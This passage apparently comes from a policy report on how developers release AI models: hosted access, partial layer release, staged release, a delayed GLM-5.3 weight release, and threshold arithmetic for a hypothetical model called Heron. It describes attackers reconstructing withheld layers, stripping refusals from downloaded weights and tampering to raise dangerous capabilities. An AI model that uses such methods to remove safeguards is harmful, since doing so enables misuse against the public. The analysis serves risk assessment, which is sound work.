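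A developer that offers only hosted access keeps the most control over the model but gives up the most benefits of open release. It can recover some of those benefits by giving vetted researchers fuller access or by letting customers fine-tune the model on its servers. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer planning an eventual open release would usually leave hosted fine-tuning unrestricted, to see how people might misuse the model. This could reveal common kinds of misuse, but a patient attacker can wait until the weights are released.

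A developer can also give partial access by publishing some of a model's layers and running the rest on its own servers. This slows the model down, because the two parts have to exchange data for every token, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Casper and colleagues report that this is easy when the private portion is small, but that nobody knows how well the protection works for large models. Another option is encryption that lets users run a model without reading its weights, but it currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading ones.

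In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and stops if it finds a problem. Thinking Machines Lab recommends choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. It acknowledges that defenders need access to capable models to prepare, but that each expansion also gives access to more people who might misuse them.

In a recent example, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 but withheld the weights until August 28. KIberblick reports that the model was better at finding security flaws than the company had planned, and that the company wanted to strengthen the model's safeguards before releasing the weights. Vetted security partners tested the model before wider access began. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of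 a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay.

The delay probably helped defenders more than it improved the safeguards. Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. People who download GLM-5.3 don't have to run those systems, and Anthropic later removed the model's refusals. Security partners got time to look for flaws in their own software, but two weeks is a short time to find flaws, write fixes and get customers to install them.

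A longer delay makes sense if the developer can name the defence it is waiting for. For Heron, that might be reliable screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would make biological knowledge less useful to an attacker. If this raised the threshold to 75%, Heron would pass with 70%. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* likewise treats acceptable risk as depending on how well a society can withstand attacks. Waiting until "defences are ready" is too vague to plan around, and a developer that never defines "ready" may end up releasing when a competitor does.

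That competition is the main objection to delay. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States must make safer open-weight models a national priority or cede the global ecosystem to China. If rivals will soon publish something better than Heron, waiting protects people for only a few months. This supports releasing a model that is safer than its rivals after tampering, but it is a poor reason to release one that only refuses more often.

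Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data could produce such a model, but the developer would have to retrain it from scratch. If a filtered Heron scored 41% after the same tampering, its total would be 41 + 4 + 12 = 57%, below the original threshold of 60%. The attacks must include giving the model relevant papers, since filtering doesn't prevent it from using them. If that raised the score to 50%, the total would be 66%, and the filtered version would fail too.
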